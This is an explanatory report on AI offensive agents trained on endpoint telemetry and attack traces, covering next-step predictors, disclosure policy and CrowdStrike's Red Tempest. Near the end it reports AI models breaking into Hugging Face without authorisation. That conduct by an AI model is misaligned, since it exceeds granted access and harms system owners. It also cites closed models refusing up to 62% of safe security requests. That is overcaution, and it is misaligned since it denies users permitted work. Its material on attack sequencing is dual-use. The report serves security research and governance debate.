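# Misuse risks and governance of AI hacking agents trained on attack data

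## Endpoint logs, attack sequences and the dual-use problem

An AI hacking agent, or offensive agent, is an AI system that chooses and carries out attack steps against a computer system, with or without the owner's permission. Security companies and researchers build these agents to test defences. Some train them on attack data, which are records of what intruders or testers did on the machines they entered. Companies first gathered such records to catch intruders. A model that learns from these records how intrusions unfold could also help someone carry one out. Researchers, funders, AI companies and governments now disagree about who should hold the data and models, and on what terms.

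### What an endpoint sensor records

Endpoints are the computers, phones and servers that a network connects. Many organisations install a small monitoring program, called a sensor, on every endpoint they own. The sensor records certain events on the machine, and the stream of these records is called endpoint telemetry. According to Fidelis Security's *Endpoint Telemetry Explained*, the records usually go to a central platform, which compares them with detection rules and known threats and alerts the security staff. Software that does all this and can also block or isolate a machine is called endpoint detection and response (EDR).

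Suppose an employee opens a spreadsheet that a colleague has mailed. The sensor might write four records, invented here and simplified:

| Time | Program | What it did | Started by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Mail program | Started | Desktop |
| 09:14:40 | Mail program | Saved the file "budget" | Desktop |
| 09:14:43 | Spreadsheet program | Started and opened "budget" | Mail program |
| 09:14:51 | Spreadsheet program | Connected to the company's file server | Mail program |

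The records are useful mainly because of the last column, which lets an analyst trace the network connection back to the mail that set it off. They don't include the text of the mail or the figures in the spreadsheet. Red Canary, a security company, ranks records of program starts among the most important that a security team can collect, because anything an intruder does on a computer involves a running program (a "process").

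No endpoint sensor records everything. According to Broadcom's support page *Which categories of data is collected by a sensor?*, its Carbon Black sensors record all network connections but only "selected data" on program starts and file changes. Trend Micro's standard settings for Linux machines leave out some kinds of file events. Analysts who reconstruct an intrusion from telemetry therefore have to work around gaps that someone chose in advance, usually to limit the amount of data.

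### From records to an attack sequence

An attack sequence is the ordered series of steps in an intrusion, from first entry to the attacker's goal. *Attack Flow v3* (2022), from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, observes that defenders typically track one action at a time, while attackers usually combine several. The sequence matters because a single record seldom shows whether an action is malicious. Deleting a folder of old logs may be routine maintenance or an intruder destroying evidence, and only the surrounding steps show which.

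In *A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK*, Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues (2026) show one way to join the records. They collect detailed telemetry from Linux machines and represent it as a graph. The points are programs, commands, files and network addresses, and each line between two points is an event, such as a program starting another program, writing a file or connecting to an address. They then condense the graph and give it to a language model, which proposes labels for the steps.

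The labels come from ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the catalogue began in 2013 as part of a research project on using endpoint telemetry to find intruders already inside a network. A "tactic" is the attacker's reason for an action, such as getting credentials. A "technique" is the way of achieving it, such as copying passwords from a machine's memory, and a "procedure" is the specific way an attacker used a technique in a real case. The catalogue's section on company networks had 15 tactics and 227 techniques in the October 2026 edition, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

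If the mailed spreadsheet had come from an intruder and carried a malicious program, an analyst might label the email "initial access", the program's launch "execution", a later password theft "credential access" and the copying of files to an outside server "exfiltration". These four labels summarize what may have been many thousands of records, and another company can compare them with its own case. Labelling takes judgement because one technique can serve several tactics. In tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, the best model they ran on their own machines included the right technique in its first five guesses for about two thirds of 347 staged attacks. A leading commercial model did 24 to 28 percentage points better.

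### Telemetry, attack traces and incident reports

Telemetry is the defender's record of an attack, held by the organisation under attack and by its security vendor if the vendor runs the central platform. A large vendor can therefore hold records of intrusions at thousands of customers. Few of these records circulate. Command lines can contain passwords, and events carry user names and network addresses. Lupinacci and colleagues point out that, after a break-in, the telemetry also exposes which defences failed. They kept their whole analysis on local machines for that reason, but they did publish their own logs, which came from staged attacks with no victim.

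An attack trace records an attack from the attacker's side. It contains the actions that the attacking person or program took and their results, including failed attempts and the responses that led the attacker to try something else. If the attacker is an AI agent, the trace can also include the text in which the model worked out its next step. Red teams, which attack systems in authorised tests, have traces of their exercises. Researchers have traces of their agents' runs in test networks, and criminals have traces of their own attacks. If an AI company hosts the agent's model, the company may also have a copy of much of the trace.

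People write incident reports after an attack, often for publication, and ATT&CK draws mainly on such public reporting. These reports can appear long after the logs record the attack, as the SolarWinds case shows. Intruders entered many organisations through a software supplier and, according to Lupinacci and colleagues, stayed for about 14 months, using more than 70 ATT&CK techniques. Analysts assembled the list by hand from several companies' reports, months after the first break-in, although the victims' own logs had contained signs of the attack all along.

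Reports, telemetry and traces differ considerably in how useful they are for training an attacking model. A report gives the rough order of events but leaves out most of the detail. Telemetry has the detail, but it mixes the attacker's actions with everyone else's work and shows little of what the attacker saw. A trace pairs each situation with the action the attacker took, which is close to the form of data a model needs to learn how to act.

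### Why red teams want offensive agents

An offensive agent consists of a model, usually a large language model, that decides what to do, and a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory, permissions and limits. In an authorised test, a red team might run such an agent on a company's network while the blue team, the defenders, tries to detect it and respond.

Hacking agents are appealing mostly because they save human labour. Human experts do most penetration testing (authorised break-ins) by hand, and many organisations cannot afford it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) cites an industry estimate that the world is short of 4.7 million security workers. An agent can repeat a test after every change to a network, and defenders (the blue team) can practise against it as often as they like. Amazon put an autonomous testing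 service on general sale in March 2026.

Security testers have used automated tools for decades, but Happe and colleagues argue that agents differ from these tools in three ways at once. Unlike a conventional scanner, an agent acts differently from run to run, has open-ended effects rather than a scope set by its operator, and can be used by people with little training. A harness judged too weak to be dangerous at release may also become dangerous when it runs on newer models. Happe and Cito reported success rates 16 to 25 times higher when their research harness, Cochise, ran on a newer generation of models.

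Developers can train a model on recorded attacks to predict each step from the ones before it, much as language models are trained to predict the next piece of a text. They can also let an agent practice in an isolated test network and reinforce the runs that reach the goal. CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, has trained an attack model called Red Tempest on endpoint data. Many other agents use general-purpose models with no special training on attack logs, so how much the logs add is an open question.

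### Dual use and uplift

Defenders can use a model that predicts an intruder's next step to watch for that step or block it in advance. Red teams can use the same model to rehearse the step, and intruders can use it to decide what to do next. Security researchers call technology that can serve both protective and harmful ends "dual-use". Such systems are common in the field. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counted 113 applied systems and classified 60 of them as having either directly offensive or broadly dual-use abilities. Biologists have long used the term "dual-use research of concern" for the most worrying cases in their own field.

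Almost any security tool could help an attacker a little, so the useful measure is uplift, meaning how much a tool, model or publication adds to what an attacker could already do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain the reasoning in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, under the name "counterfactual possession". Publishing something adds little risk if attackers would have worked it out themselves or got it from one another. It also does little for people who lack the skill to apply it. The people who gain most are those who can use the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing anyway. Because every group could say this, they propose that researchers ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

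In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to uplift from proofs of concept, which are small demonstrations that a flaw in a program is real. Three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with a higher rating meaning that less work remained before someone could misuse it. Two AI models then tried to build working exploits (code that lets an attacker take advantage of a flaw) with and without the proof of concept. At the highest rating, the proof of concept raised one model's successes from 15 of 27 tasks to 26, and the other's from 21 to 26. The same proofs of concept gave the second model less uplift because it could already do most of the tasks unaided. Pairs of experts gave identical scores only about half the time, though they agreed in 82% of cases on whether a proof of concept fell in the safer or the riskier half of the scale.

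### Full publication or coordinated disclosure

Security researchers faced this sort of problem long before AI agents existed, when they argued about what to do after finding a flaw in somebody else's software. The finder can publish the details immediately, which is called full publication, or tell the affected party privately and publish after there has been time for a fix. The second approach is called coordinated disclosure, though its supporters often call it responsible disclosure.

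*It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001) argued against publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting software flaws, because administrators don't need them to install a fix. Scott Culp managed Microsoft's security response centre, and a series of computer worms had just done billions of dollars of damage. He wrote that every one of these worms exploited flaws for which such instructions had been published, and that some reused the published code down to the file names. Publication had also failed to frighten users into protecting themselves, since few had installed fixes that had been available for as much as a year.

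The security writer Bruce Schneier replied within weeks in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (2001) and expanded the argument in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007). He argued that secrecy helps only if attackers cannot find flaws themselves and vendors will fix flaws the public doesn't know about, and he thought both assumptions were false. Flaws hurt customers far more than vendors, and by his account vendors ignored private reports, or dismissed flaws as "theoretical", until researchers began publishing full details. In his view, coordinated disclosure works only while vendors face the threat of publication.

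Disclosure deadlines became the usual compromise. Since 2021, Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, has given vendors 90 days to produce a fix and users up to 30 more to install it. AI is now shortening these periods. Silvanovich (2026), writing for Project Zero in *Policy and Disclosure*, says the team finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that outsiders, including malicious ones, are more likely to find the same flaws. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the team's deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The AI company Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws that its models find and 45 days for others, under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, which applies to reports from January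 2027.

The two organisations disagree about the value of waiting to publish full technical details once a fix is out. Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Silvanovich thinks such a delay is no longer meaningful, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the fix almost at once. If that is right, the delay mainly keeps the details from defenders.

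Coordinated disclosure suits offensive agents badly because it assumes a particular flaw and somebody who can repair it. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that AI researchers were borrowing arguments for openness from computer security, where a patch often takes weeks to write and then spreads automatically. They warned that many misuses of AI have no such remedy. Attack agents are a mixed case, since vendors can patch the individual flaws that an agent exploits, but nobody can patch its general ability to look for more. Happe and colleagues conclude that the developer of a general-purpose agent has no single vendor to warn before releasing it. They still recommend that researchers report each flaw the agent finds through the usual disclosure process.

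### What can be restricted

Shevlane and Dafoe write that researchers can release results, code, datasets, trained networks and finished tools separately, and can choose who receives them. Developers of attack agents could therefore restrict the data, the code, the model, the findings or who may use the agent.

Withholding the data, whether telemetry or traces, makes it harder for others to train a similar model but doesn't affect models that already exist. Withholding code, especially the harness, mainly hinders less skilled attackers, because a capable group can often rebuild it from a good description. The trained model matters most to people who can't afford to train their own. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor use and cut off abusers. Releasing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, permanently gives up that control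 and lets users remove the safeguards. An author can publish general findings in a paper and privately send vendors the specific flaws that an agent discovered.

Restricting users limits who may have a capability without changing the capability itself. Providers can vet access by checking each customer's identity and purpose, and governments have used export controls on intrusion software to similar effect. The alternative is to judge each request by its content, which the models that Saebo and colleagues tested did poorly. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

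## Reading and predicting attacks from security logs

Security companies trained models on attack data long before language models could run an attack, because they had far more alerts than people could read. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security teams whose analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of these came from real attacks. Security products also tend to report a multi-step attack as many separate alerts. Researchers have responded with models that recognise the attack sequence behind the alerts. Some also predict the intruder's next step, which raises the question of whether an intruder could use them too.

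### Tiresias

In *Tiresias* (2018), Shen, Mariconti and colleagues presented a system that predicts which security event will happen next on a computer, so that a defender can prepare for it. Earlier systems had predicted yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a company would suffer a data breach.

Their data came from customers of the security company Symantec who had agreed to share it. The customers' machines ran intrusion prevention software, which compares activity with "signatures" (patterns typical of known attacks or suspicious behaviour) and logs an event at every match. The researchers collected 3.4 billion events on 27 days between November 2017 and February 2018, from about 740,000 machines a day. The events fell into 4,495 types. These logs record much less than endpoint telemetry, which also covers ordinary activity that matches no signature.

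Tiresias uses the events a machine has logged so far to estimate the probability that each of 4,495 event types comes next, then picks the most probable one. Suppose a machine has logged a scan of its web server and then a login attempt with a default password. Tiresias might give a 70% chance to an attempt on a known flaw in the server's software and divide the other 30% among the remaining types.

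The system uses a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what came before. The memory matters because real logs are messy. In an example from Shen and colleagues, three machines logged the steps of the same web-server attack in different orders, with alerts from unrelated attacks in between.

The researchers tested Tiresias by hiding the last event on machines not used for training and counting how often it predicted that event exactly. On data from the same day as the training data, it was right 81% to 83% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only the preceding event scored 52% to 62%, and one that used the preceding two scored 54% to 67%. The simple models' scores suggest that many alerts follow one another in routine ways. Shen and colleagues say that automated scripts carry out most of the attacks that such products detect,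 which may explain the pattern.

The paper's headline precision of "up to 0.93" comes from tests on data from early 2018. Models trained in the first days of November scored about 79% on 23 November and about 93% in February, without retraining. Precision jumped in December because the alerts changed. One of the three most common alerts became roughly ten times rarer that month, probably because companies had installed patches.

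Shen and colleagues also named several limits. Tiresias can predict only events that have a signature, so it cannot predict a new kind of attack until somebody writes a signature for it. Its data exclude anything that another security product has already blocked. It has too few examples of rare events to predict them well, and it may rely on accidental correlations, which are hard to find inside a neural network. The researchers did not consider attackers who might use the system's predictions, only those who might try to fool it.

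### From research to products

Training a good predictor takes data from many organisations, and they may be unwilling to share it. Naseri, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this problem in *Cerberus* with federated learning. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own events and sends only the updated model to a central server, which averages all the copies and sends the result back. The researchers simulated this with a week of events from 5,419 organisations and 2 million machines. Precision fell from 0.84 when they pooled all the data to 0.69 with federated learning. About 80% of the organisations still got better predictions from the shared model than from a model trained on their own data alone.

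Other researchers have predicted ATT&CK techniques instead of alerts. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system by Kuwano and colleagues that works like a shop's product recommender, with attacker groups as the customers and techniques as the products. It predicts which techniques a group will use next from those it has used so far.

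Security vendors now sell this kind of prediction. In April 2025 Broadcom, which owns the Symantec product line, announced a feature called Incident Prediction (Broadcom, 2025). Broadcom trained it on more than 500,000 attack sequences compiled by its own investigators, and it predicts an intruder's next four or five moves. Its designers took the idea from language models, which predict the next word. According to Broadcom's *Arms Race* (2025), an analyst sees a list of likely next steps with a percentage for each and chooses which to block. The affected machines can keep running, whereas security teams have often had to shut down machines or whole networks while they investigated.

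Broadcom advertises predictions with "up to 100% confidence". This confidence is the model's own estimate, so a buyer would also need to know how often the predictions come true.

Microsoft's Defender has a similar feature called predictive shielding, which the company's documentation (Microsoft) still labels a preview. Once Defender has isolated a compromised machine, the feature predicts where the attacker will go next and strengthens the defences there. Microsoft says the feature often narrows tens of thousands of possible paths to a few. In a case study, Microsoft (2026) credits it with helping to stop a ransomware attack, in which criminals try to encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment. Defender also cut off more than a dozen compromised entities, such as user accounts, during that response, so it is hard to tell how much the prediction contributed.

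### Trace2ATT&CK

Trace2ATT&CK, built by Lupinacci and colleagues, turns Linux telemetry into ATT&CK labels but does not make predictions. It is meant for an analyst who already has an alert, knows roughly when the attack took place, and needs to work out what the intruder was doing.

The evaluation used 347 staged attacks from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack simulations, each with an ATT&CK label. The researchers launched each simulation with a single command and recorded what the machine did. The logs contained almost 22 million lines, or about 62,000 per attack. Each command started an average of 24 program runs.

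Logs of 62,000 lines are hard for both analysts and language models to process. When Lupinacci and colleagues gave the raw logs to their best local model, the input was too long in more than half the cases, and the model identified the right technique in only 16% of all tests. It did about four times better with a condensed graph that kept only programs and commands and merged repeated steps. A fuller graph that also included files and network connections gave slightly better answers when it fitted into the model's input, but it was too long nearly half the time.

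About half of the simulated attacks failed partway, usually because the machine lacked a program or the user lacked permission. The best local model identified the technique about as often in failed attacks (69%) as in successful ones (65%), so defenders could use the system to interpret blocked attacks. But it identified the exact variant of the technique in 31% of failed attacks, compared with 60% of successful ones.

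Real incidents would probably be harder. Each simulation had one correct label, but a real intrusion can combine dozens of techniques. The researchers also told the system when the attack had happened. Atomic Red Team is public, so the models may have seen some of the simulations in training, although the researchers masked the technique codes in the commands.

### Whether a prediction helps an attacker

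The worry is that predictors might give beginners some of an experienced attacker's judgement about which steps tend to follow which. A model trained on half a million attack sequences draws on more cases than any one person could. It would most help people who can carry out the individual steps but don't know how to order them.

Some evidence suggests that this knowledge is hard to acquire. For *AttackSeqBench*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked three security experts questions about attack sequences described in published reports. The experts answered 63% correctly on average, but only 51% when they had to choose the attacker's goal at some stage of the attack from four options. A language model wrote the questions, so the errors may partly reflect unclear wording, although the experts rated most of the questions clear and answerable.

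Specialised training can also make up for a model's smaller size. In the Trace2ATT&CK tests, a small model trained on security material identified the right technique 49% of the time, compared with 35% for a general-purpose model almost nine times as large. However, both models were labelling past attacks, and a model that labels well is not necessarily good at planning.

The main counterargument is that predicting an attack step is far from being able to carry it out. Tiresias outputs the name of an alert, such as an attempt to exploit a particular flaw. It supplies no code for the attempt and has no information about whether it would succeed against a given target. Knowing that other attackers often try a flaw next is of little use to someone who cannot exploit it. A proof of concept like those Saebo and colleagues studied is much closer to something an attacker can use.

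A predictor learns from attacks that somebody noticed. In the web-server attack that Shen and colleagues examined most closely, Symantec's software blocked the individual steps and the attack appears to have failed. A model trained on such events learns what unsuccessful attackers tried, while successful intruders may be missing from the data altogether. Prinos and Brush cite a comparison in which most of eleven commercial EDR products neither blocked nor logged the majority of staged attacks. They also cite a finding that the detection rules of three products covered only about half of ATT&CK's techniques.

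This objection is strong against models trained on alerts but weaker against models trained on full telemetry. A sensor that records every program start will record an intruder's programs even if no rule marks them as suspicious. If investigators later discover the intrusion, they can recover steps that raised no alert at the time.

Attackers can also learn attack sequences from other sources. Ma and colleagues automatically extracted sequences from 408 published reports and released both the code and the data. Large general-purpose models seem to have absorbed much of the public material already. Lupinacci and colleagues found that giving their local models relevant passages from the ATT&CK catalogue improved every one. Claude Sonnet 5, the commercial model in their comparison, did not measurably benefit from the passages, which suggests that it already had the information.

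Public sources lack the detail and number of cases found in private logs, which few organisations hold. According to Prinos and Brush, six leading vendors account for 57.7% of the corporate endpoint security market. Broadcom presents this concentration as a reason for optimism, since defenders have large private datasets of analysed attacks while attackers depend mostly on public AI systems. Broadcom has an interest in saying so because it sells products built on such data, but its basic point about access is hard to dispute.

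The last two arguments are in tension. If attackers can learn nearly as much from public reports as from private logs, the vendors' data gives defenders less of an advantage than Broadcom believes. If the private data is much better, its scarcity makes misuse less likely but a leak more serious, because a leaked model trained on it would give attackers something they cannot get elsewhere.

None of the studies described here directly measured how much a predictor helps attackers. Doing so would mean giving it to one group of authorised testers, withholding it from another, and comparing how far each group got. Judging from indirect evidence, a model that outputs alert names or ATT&CK labels probably adds little to what a capable attacker can already find. This is less clear for models that produce detailed actions, and attack models such as CrowdStrike's Red Tempest need to be assessed separately.

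### Leaked logs and leaked models

Leaked logs can do harm even if nobody trains a model on them. Lupinacci and colleagues point out that telemetry from an incident shows which defences failed, which machines the intruder controls and which routes to higher privileges worked. Anyone who obtained this telemetry during the incident response could attack the same organisation again with much less effort. Naseri and colleagues similarly note that alerts can reveal an organisation's network layout and security policies.

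Leaked logs harm particular victims, and the harm shrinks as they change their passwords and fix the weaknesses the logs reveal. A leaked model reveals less about any particular victim, but its general knowledge can stay useful for longer. Tiresias, for example, still predicted well three months after its training.

Lupinacci and colleagues argue that defenders should analyse telemetry on their own machines because of what it reveals. They assume that an outside AI provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it delivers the service as promised but may look at whatever its customers send. Even a provider that doesn't look can expose data by accident. They cite a 2025 case in which security researchers found an AI company's database exposed on the internet, containing users' chat histories and secret access keys. A provider might also train a later model on customers' data, and parts of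 it could appear in the model's answers.

The commercial model was much more accurate than any local one. Lupinacci and colleagues could make this comparison safely because their logs, like many in published collections, came from staged attacks. A company in the middle of a real incident would have to choose between more accurate answers and tighter control of its data. The difference in control is smaller for the many companies that already send telemetry to their EDR vendor. Local analysis saves them from trusting another outside party, but the vendor still has a copy.

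Models can also leak information about the logs they were trained on. Naseri and colleagues tested whether one participant in federated learning could tell if particular events had been in another participant's training data. The best method was right 78% of the time with two organisations taking part, but 54% with five, which is barely better than chance. A real system would have many more participants. The risk also depends on what the training data contains. The Cerberus model learned from numbers that stood for event types, so it had no passwords to reveal. A language model trained on raw command lines might well have memorised some.

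Measures that protect the logs can make the model harder to control. Federated learning keeps each organisation's events on its own systems, but gives every participant a copy of the trained model. The Cerberus experiment had 5,419 participating organisations. Shen and colleagues suggested going further and installing the 31-megabyte Tiresias model on each protected machine. A developer has little hope of keeping such a widely distributed model from attackers. A vendor that keeps the model on its own servers avoids this problem, but it has usually had to collect its customers' logs in one place first.

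## CrowdStrike's Red Tempest, an attack model trained on endpoint data

On 1 September 2026 CrowdStrike announced SafeMind, a family of security models with the harnesses that run them. It launched with a red-team model, Red Tempest, which looks for ways into a network as an attacker equipped with AI would, and a blue-team model, Blue Solano, which works out how to detect or block the attack. According to CrowdStrike (2026), the harnesses run the two models against each other in a continuous loop so that both improve. CrowdStrike built Red Tempest to carry out the steps of an intrusion, whereas a model like Tiresias only predicts an intruder's likely next step.

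CrowdStrike says it builds the models from Nemotron, a family of open-weight models from the chip company NVIDIA, but it isn't entirely clear whether this includes Red Tempest. SiliconANGLE's *Cybersecurity gets its own model family* (2026), which draws on an interview with executives from both companies, describes both models as further-trained versions of Nemotron. NVIDIA's launch post (2026) and *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*, by the industry analyst Montenegro (2026), describe only the defensive model this way. If Red Tempest is a version of Nemotron, anyone can already download its starting point, and a thief who stole a copy would gain only what CrowdStrike's further training added.

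### The training data and the customers it came from

CrowdStrike trained SafeMind's models partly on telemetry from Falcon, its security platform, whose sensors run on customers' machines. It also used its threat intelligence (research on attackers), the notes its analysts attach to events while monitoring customers' systems, and data from fifteen years of helping organisations respond to break-ins. The company has not said which data went into which model, so outsiders can't tell how much telemetry Red Tempest was trained on.

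In a separate announcement about the laboratory behind SafeMind, CrowdStrike (2026) says that Falcon produces trillions of events a day and that front-line analysts label every signal. People could not read that many events, so software presumably applies most of the labels. The labels help separate an intruder's actions from ordinary work. A predictor trained on alerts can miss intruders who got past the defences, but responders study those intruders too, so the incident records may help cover them.

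CrowdStrike argues that an attack model needs this kind of data. Its *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* says that AI red teaming is of little use when it relies on invented scenarios or artificial data that don't resemble real intrusions. A blue team that practises only against unrealistic attacks may prepare for the wrong ones.

The training data comes from other organisations' computers, as SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab* (2026) points out. On its page about the laboratory, CrowdStrike writes that "every breach we've stopped has trained the model". Shen and colleagues trained Tiresias on data from customers who had agreed to share it. When CrowdStrike announced SafeMind, it did not say whether customers had agreed to this use of their telemetry or could refuse it, or whether it had removed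 passwords and user names before training. Customers' contracts may settle some of these points. But customers may distinguish between pooling telemetry to improve everyone's detection rules, which EDR vendors have long done, and using it to train an attack model.

SafeMind also uses telemetry to build a "digital twin", a replica of one customer's network where the models can attack and defend without touching the real one. A technology chief at a CrowdStrike partner company told CRN (*CrowdStrike SafeMind Gives Frontier AI To Defenders*, 2026) that the replica draws on everything CrowdStrike's telemetry shows about a customer, including its user accounts, software and known weaknesses. Consent is simpler here because the customer whose data is used also benefits. Still, when CrowdStrike's models were to attack a replica of NVIDIA's own infrastructure, NVIDIA took care to supply a written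 description with the sensitive details removed.

NVIDIA presents the open-weight base as good for privacy because CrowdStrike could train on its threat data without sending it to an outside provider. By this NVIDIA presumably means that no other AI developer received the data, since CrowdStrike rented computing capacity from the cloud company CoreWeave to train and run the models. CrowdStrike's data and trained models were therefore probably on another company's hardware for some time.

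### NVIDIA's test

NVIDIA, which helped to design SafeMind, has published the most detailed test of the system. As NVIDIA describes it, the test ran in an isolated environment modelled on the company's computing infrastructure and went through four stages:

1. The attacking harness carried out an attack on the replica. It kept a trace of every action while Falcon sensors recorded the telemetry.
2. The defending harness received both the trace and the telemetry. It reconstructed as much of the attack as it could and checked which existing detection rules had fired and which steps they had missed.
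3. The defending harness wrote new rules, tried them on the recorded telemetry and corrected the ones that failed.
4. A fresh attack with the same objective tested the new rules, and the cycle began again.

In the second stage, the defending agent has a trace of exactly what the attacker did, so it can see where the sensors or the rules fell short. A company under a real attack has only its telemetry and must guess at the rest.

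NVIDIA and CrowdStrike designed the defending harness to catch mistakes that language models tend to make when they write detection rules. An agent could look up which kinds of records the sensors produce, so that it didn't invent any. Automatic checks rejected rules that named a specific machine, user or network address, because such rules would catch the recorded attack but miss the same attack on another machine. A separate model that had not seen the earlier work then reviewed each rule.

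NVIDIA first measured how many of the agent's rules caught the recorded attack they were based on. With a standard harness and a general Nemotron model, an average of 16.5% did over eight sessions. The figure was 41.9% over six sessions with the specialised harness, extra background information and a second Nemotron model that CrowdStrike had trained to write rules. NVIDIA attributes the gain to the whole system because it changed the harness and the models together. Some gain on this measure was also to be expected, because the specialised harness tested each rule against the recorded attack and sent back those that missed it.

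The harder test used eight new attacks from the same family of scenarios. NVIDIA compared the rules from its open-model system with those from a "frontier system" built around one of the most capable general-purpose models, which it does not name. It tested only rules that had caught the recorded attack.

| Result on eight new attacks | Open-model system | Frontier system |
|---|---|---|
| Rules tested | 11 | 35 |
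| Rules that caught at least one attack | 5 (45%) | 10 (29%) |
| Average detections per rule | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Rules that caught an attack and stayed quiet on harmless activity | 4 | 9 |
| Attacks those quiet rules caught between them | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Rules that also passed a final quality review | 3 | 0 |

A larger share of the open-model system's rules worked on new attacks, but the frontier system produced twice as many working rules. The numbers are so small that chance could explain the difference in rates. If one fewer open-model rule had fired, that system's rate would have been 36%. The quality review favours the open system more clearly. To pass, a rule had to avoid firing on harmless traffic and rely on several signs of the attacker's behaviour. The three rules that passed together caught all eight attacks.

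NVIDIA acknowledges that the test has limits and should not serve as a general benchmark. It covered only one family of scenarios and produced small sets of rules. It also included little harmless traffic, so the results do not show how many false alarms the rules would raise in a working company. The harness malfunctioned in three of the eight new attacks, but NVIDIA kept them because their telemetry was complete. NVIDIA also has an interest in the outcome because the open-model system runs on its models.

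### Red Tempest's unmeasured attacking ability

All of these figures measure defence, and neither company appears to have published a score for Red Tempest's ability to break into systems. NVIDIA's technical account refers to a "red-agent harness" without naming the model inside it. That model could have been Red Tempest, but SafeMind's harnesses also work with other companies' models. NVIDIA tracked the attacks by checking traces and telemetry for set milestones, so it probably knows how far each attack got, but it did not publish those results.

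The figures CrowdStrike announced at the launch also concern defence. The company reported that SafeMind had a 29% higher detection rate than leading frontier models and open-source alternatives, six times faster repair of problems, and 99% lower costs. According to SiliconANGLE, CrowdStrike did not name the models it compared SafeMind with or explain its method. NVIDIA's technical account cites another internal CrowdStrike evaluation, in which Blue Solano was 13% more accurate than the best proprietary model tested and cost 97% less.

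It is even harder to say what the endpoint telemetry contributed, because there is no public comparison between Red Tempest and a version trained without it. The few details NVIDIA gives about the rule-writing model suggest that raw customer telemetry was not the main data used for fine-tuning. CrowdStrike fine-tuned that model on 9,349 examples of writing and repairing rules, which combined requests reworded by a Nemotron model, real error messages from CrowdStrike's log-search software, and reasoning written by a larger Nemotron model. In a later stage, the model practised on synthetic logs. An earlier stage used "cybersecurity knowledge", which NVIDIA does not describe further and which may have included telemetry.

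A company has good reasons to keep the details of an attack model private, but publishing the model's success rate on a test network would give attackers little help. Customers and regulators could use that rate to judge how carefully CrowdStrike needs to guard the model. The claim that training on private endpoint data produces a much better attack model is plausible but has not been tested in public.

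### CrowdStrike's case for building it

CrowdStrike's main argument is that attackers already have powerful AI and defenders need something to match it. At the launch, chief executive George Kurtz said that "the attackers had frontier AI, and the defenders didn't". Daniel Bernard, the chief business officer, told SiliconANGLE that frontier models had so far mostly benefited attackers. *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that Kurtz said in December that almost half of the attacks the company tracks were AI-assisted. That term could cover anything from a well-written fraudulent email to an intrusion that an agent runs by itself.

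The company also stresses speed. "Breakout time" is how long an intruder takes to get from the first machine to others on the network. It used to be hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Breakout time hits zero as CrowdStrike unveils autonomous red teaming* (2026). On the page for its vulnerability-finding service, CrowdStrike gives 27 seconds as the fastest time it has seen from a criminal group. That is an extreme case, but no human team could respond that quickly, so a defender would have to prepare in advance. One way to prepare is to run an attack model continuously on a replica.

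Bill Fryberger, who leads cybersecurity advice in the Americas for the consultancy EY, told CRN that frontier models had mostly given defenders longer lists of problems to fix. A system that finds an attack path and writes a rule to detect it would save work. Testing on a replica also avoids the danger of attacking live systems. EY is a major CrowdStrike partner and stands to earn money from SafeMind, but Fryberger's complaint about workload is credible, given how many alerts analysts already had to handle.

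Kurtz's claim that defenders lacked frontier AI is overstated. Since April, CrowdStrike had been using models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find customers' vulnerabilities. It would be fairer to say that defenders lacked a model specialised in detecting and repairing problems. That is a good argument for Blue Solano but a weaker one for Red Tempest, because a general-purpose model could also play the attacker in SafeMind's loop. The case for a specialised attack model depends on its being more realistic or cheaper than a general one, and CrowdStrike has published no comparison on either point.

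Kurtz's main example of why defenders need frontier AI was a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The intruders were OpenAI's own models acting without authorisation. Montenegro observes that the most vivid cases so far have involved models misbehaving under test as much as criminals using models. The break-in is a reason to improve defences, but also a reason for caution about training new attack models and running them in test environments.

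### Who can use the models

Most customers are supposed to use SafeMind inside Falcon. Organisations that want a model or harness by itself will need "trusted access", CrowdStrike's term for vetted access, through the Project QuiltWorks programme. Montenegro reports that CrowdStrike is withholding the models from broad release "on guardrail grounds". *CrowdStrike and NVIDIA Launch Dual-Use Cybersecurity AI* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that, at launch, the company had announced neither general availability nor a price.

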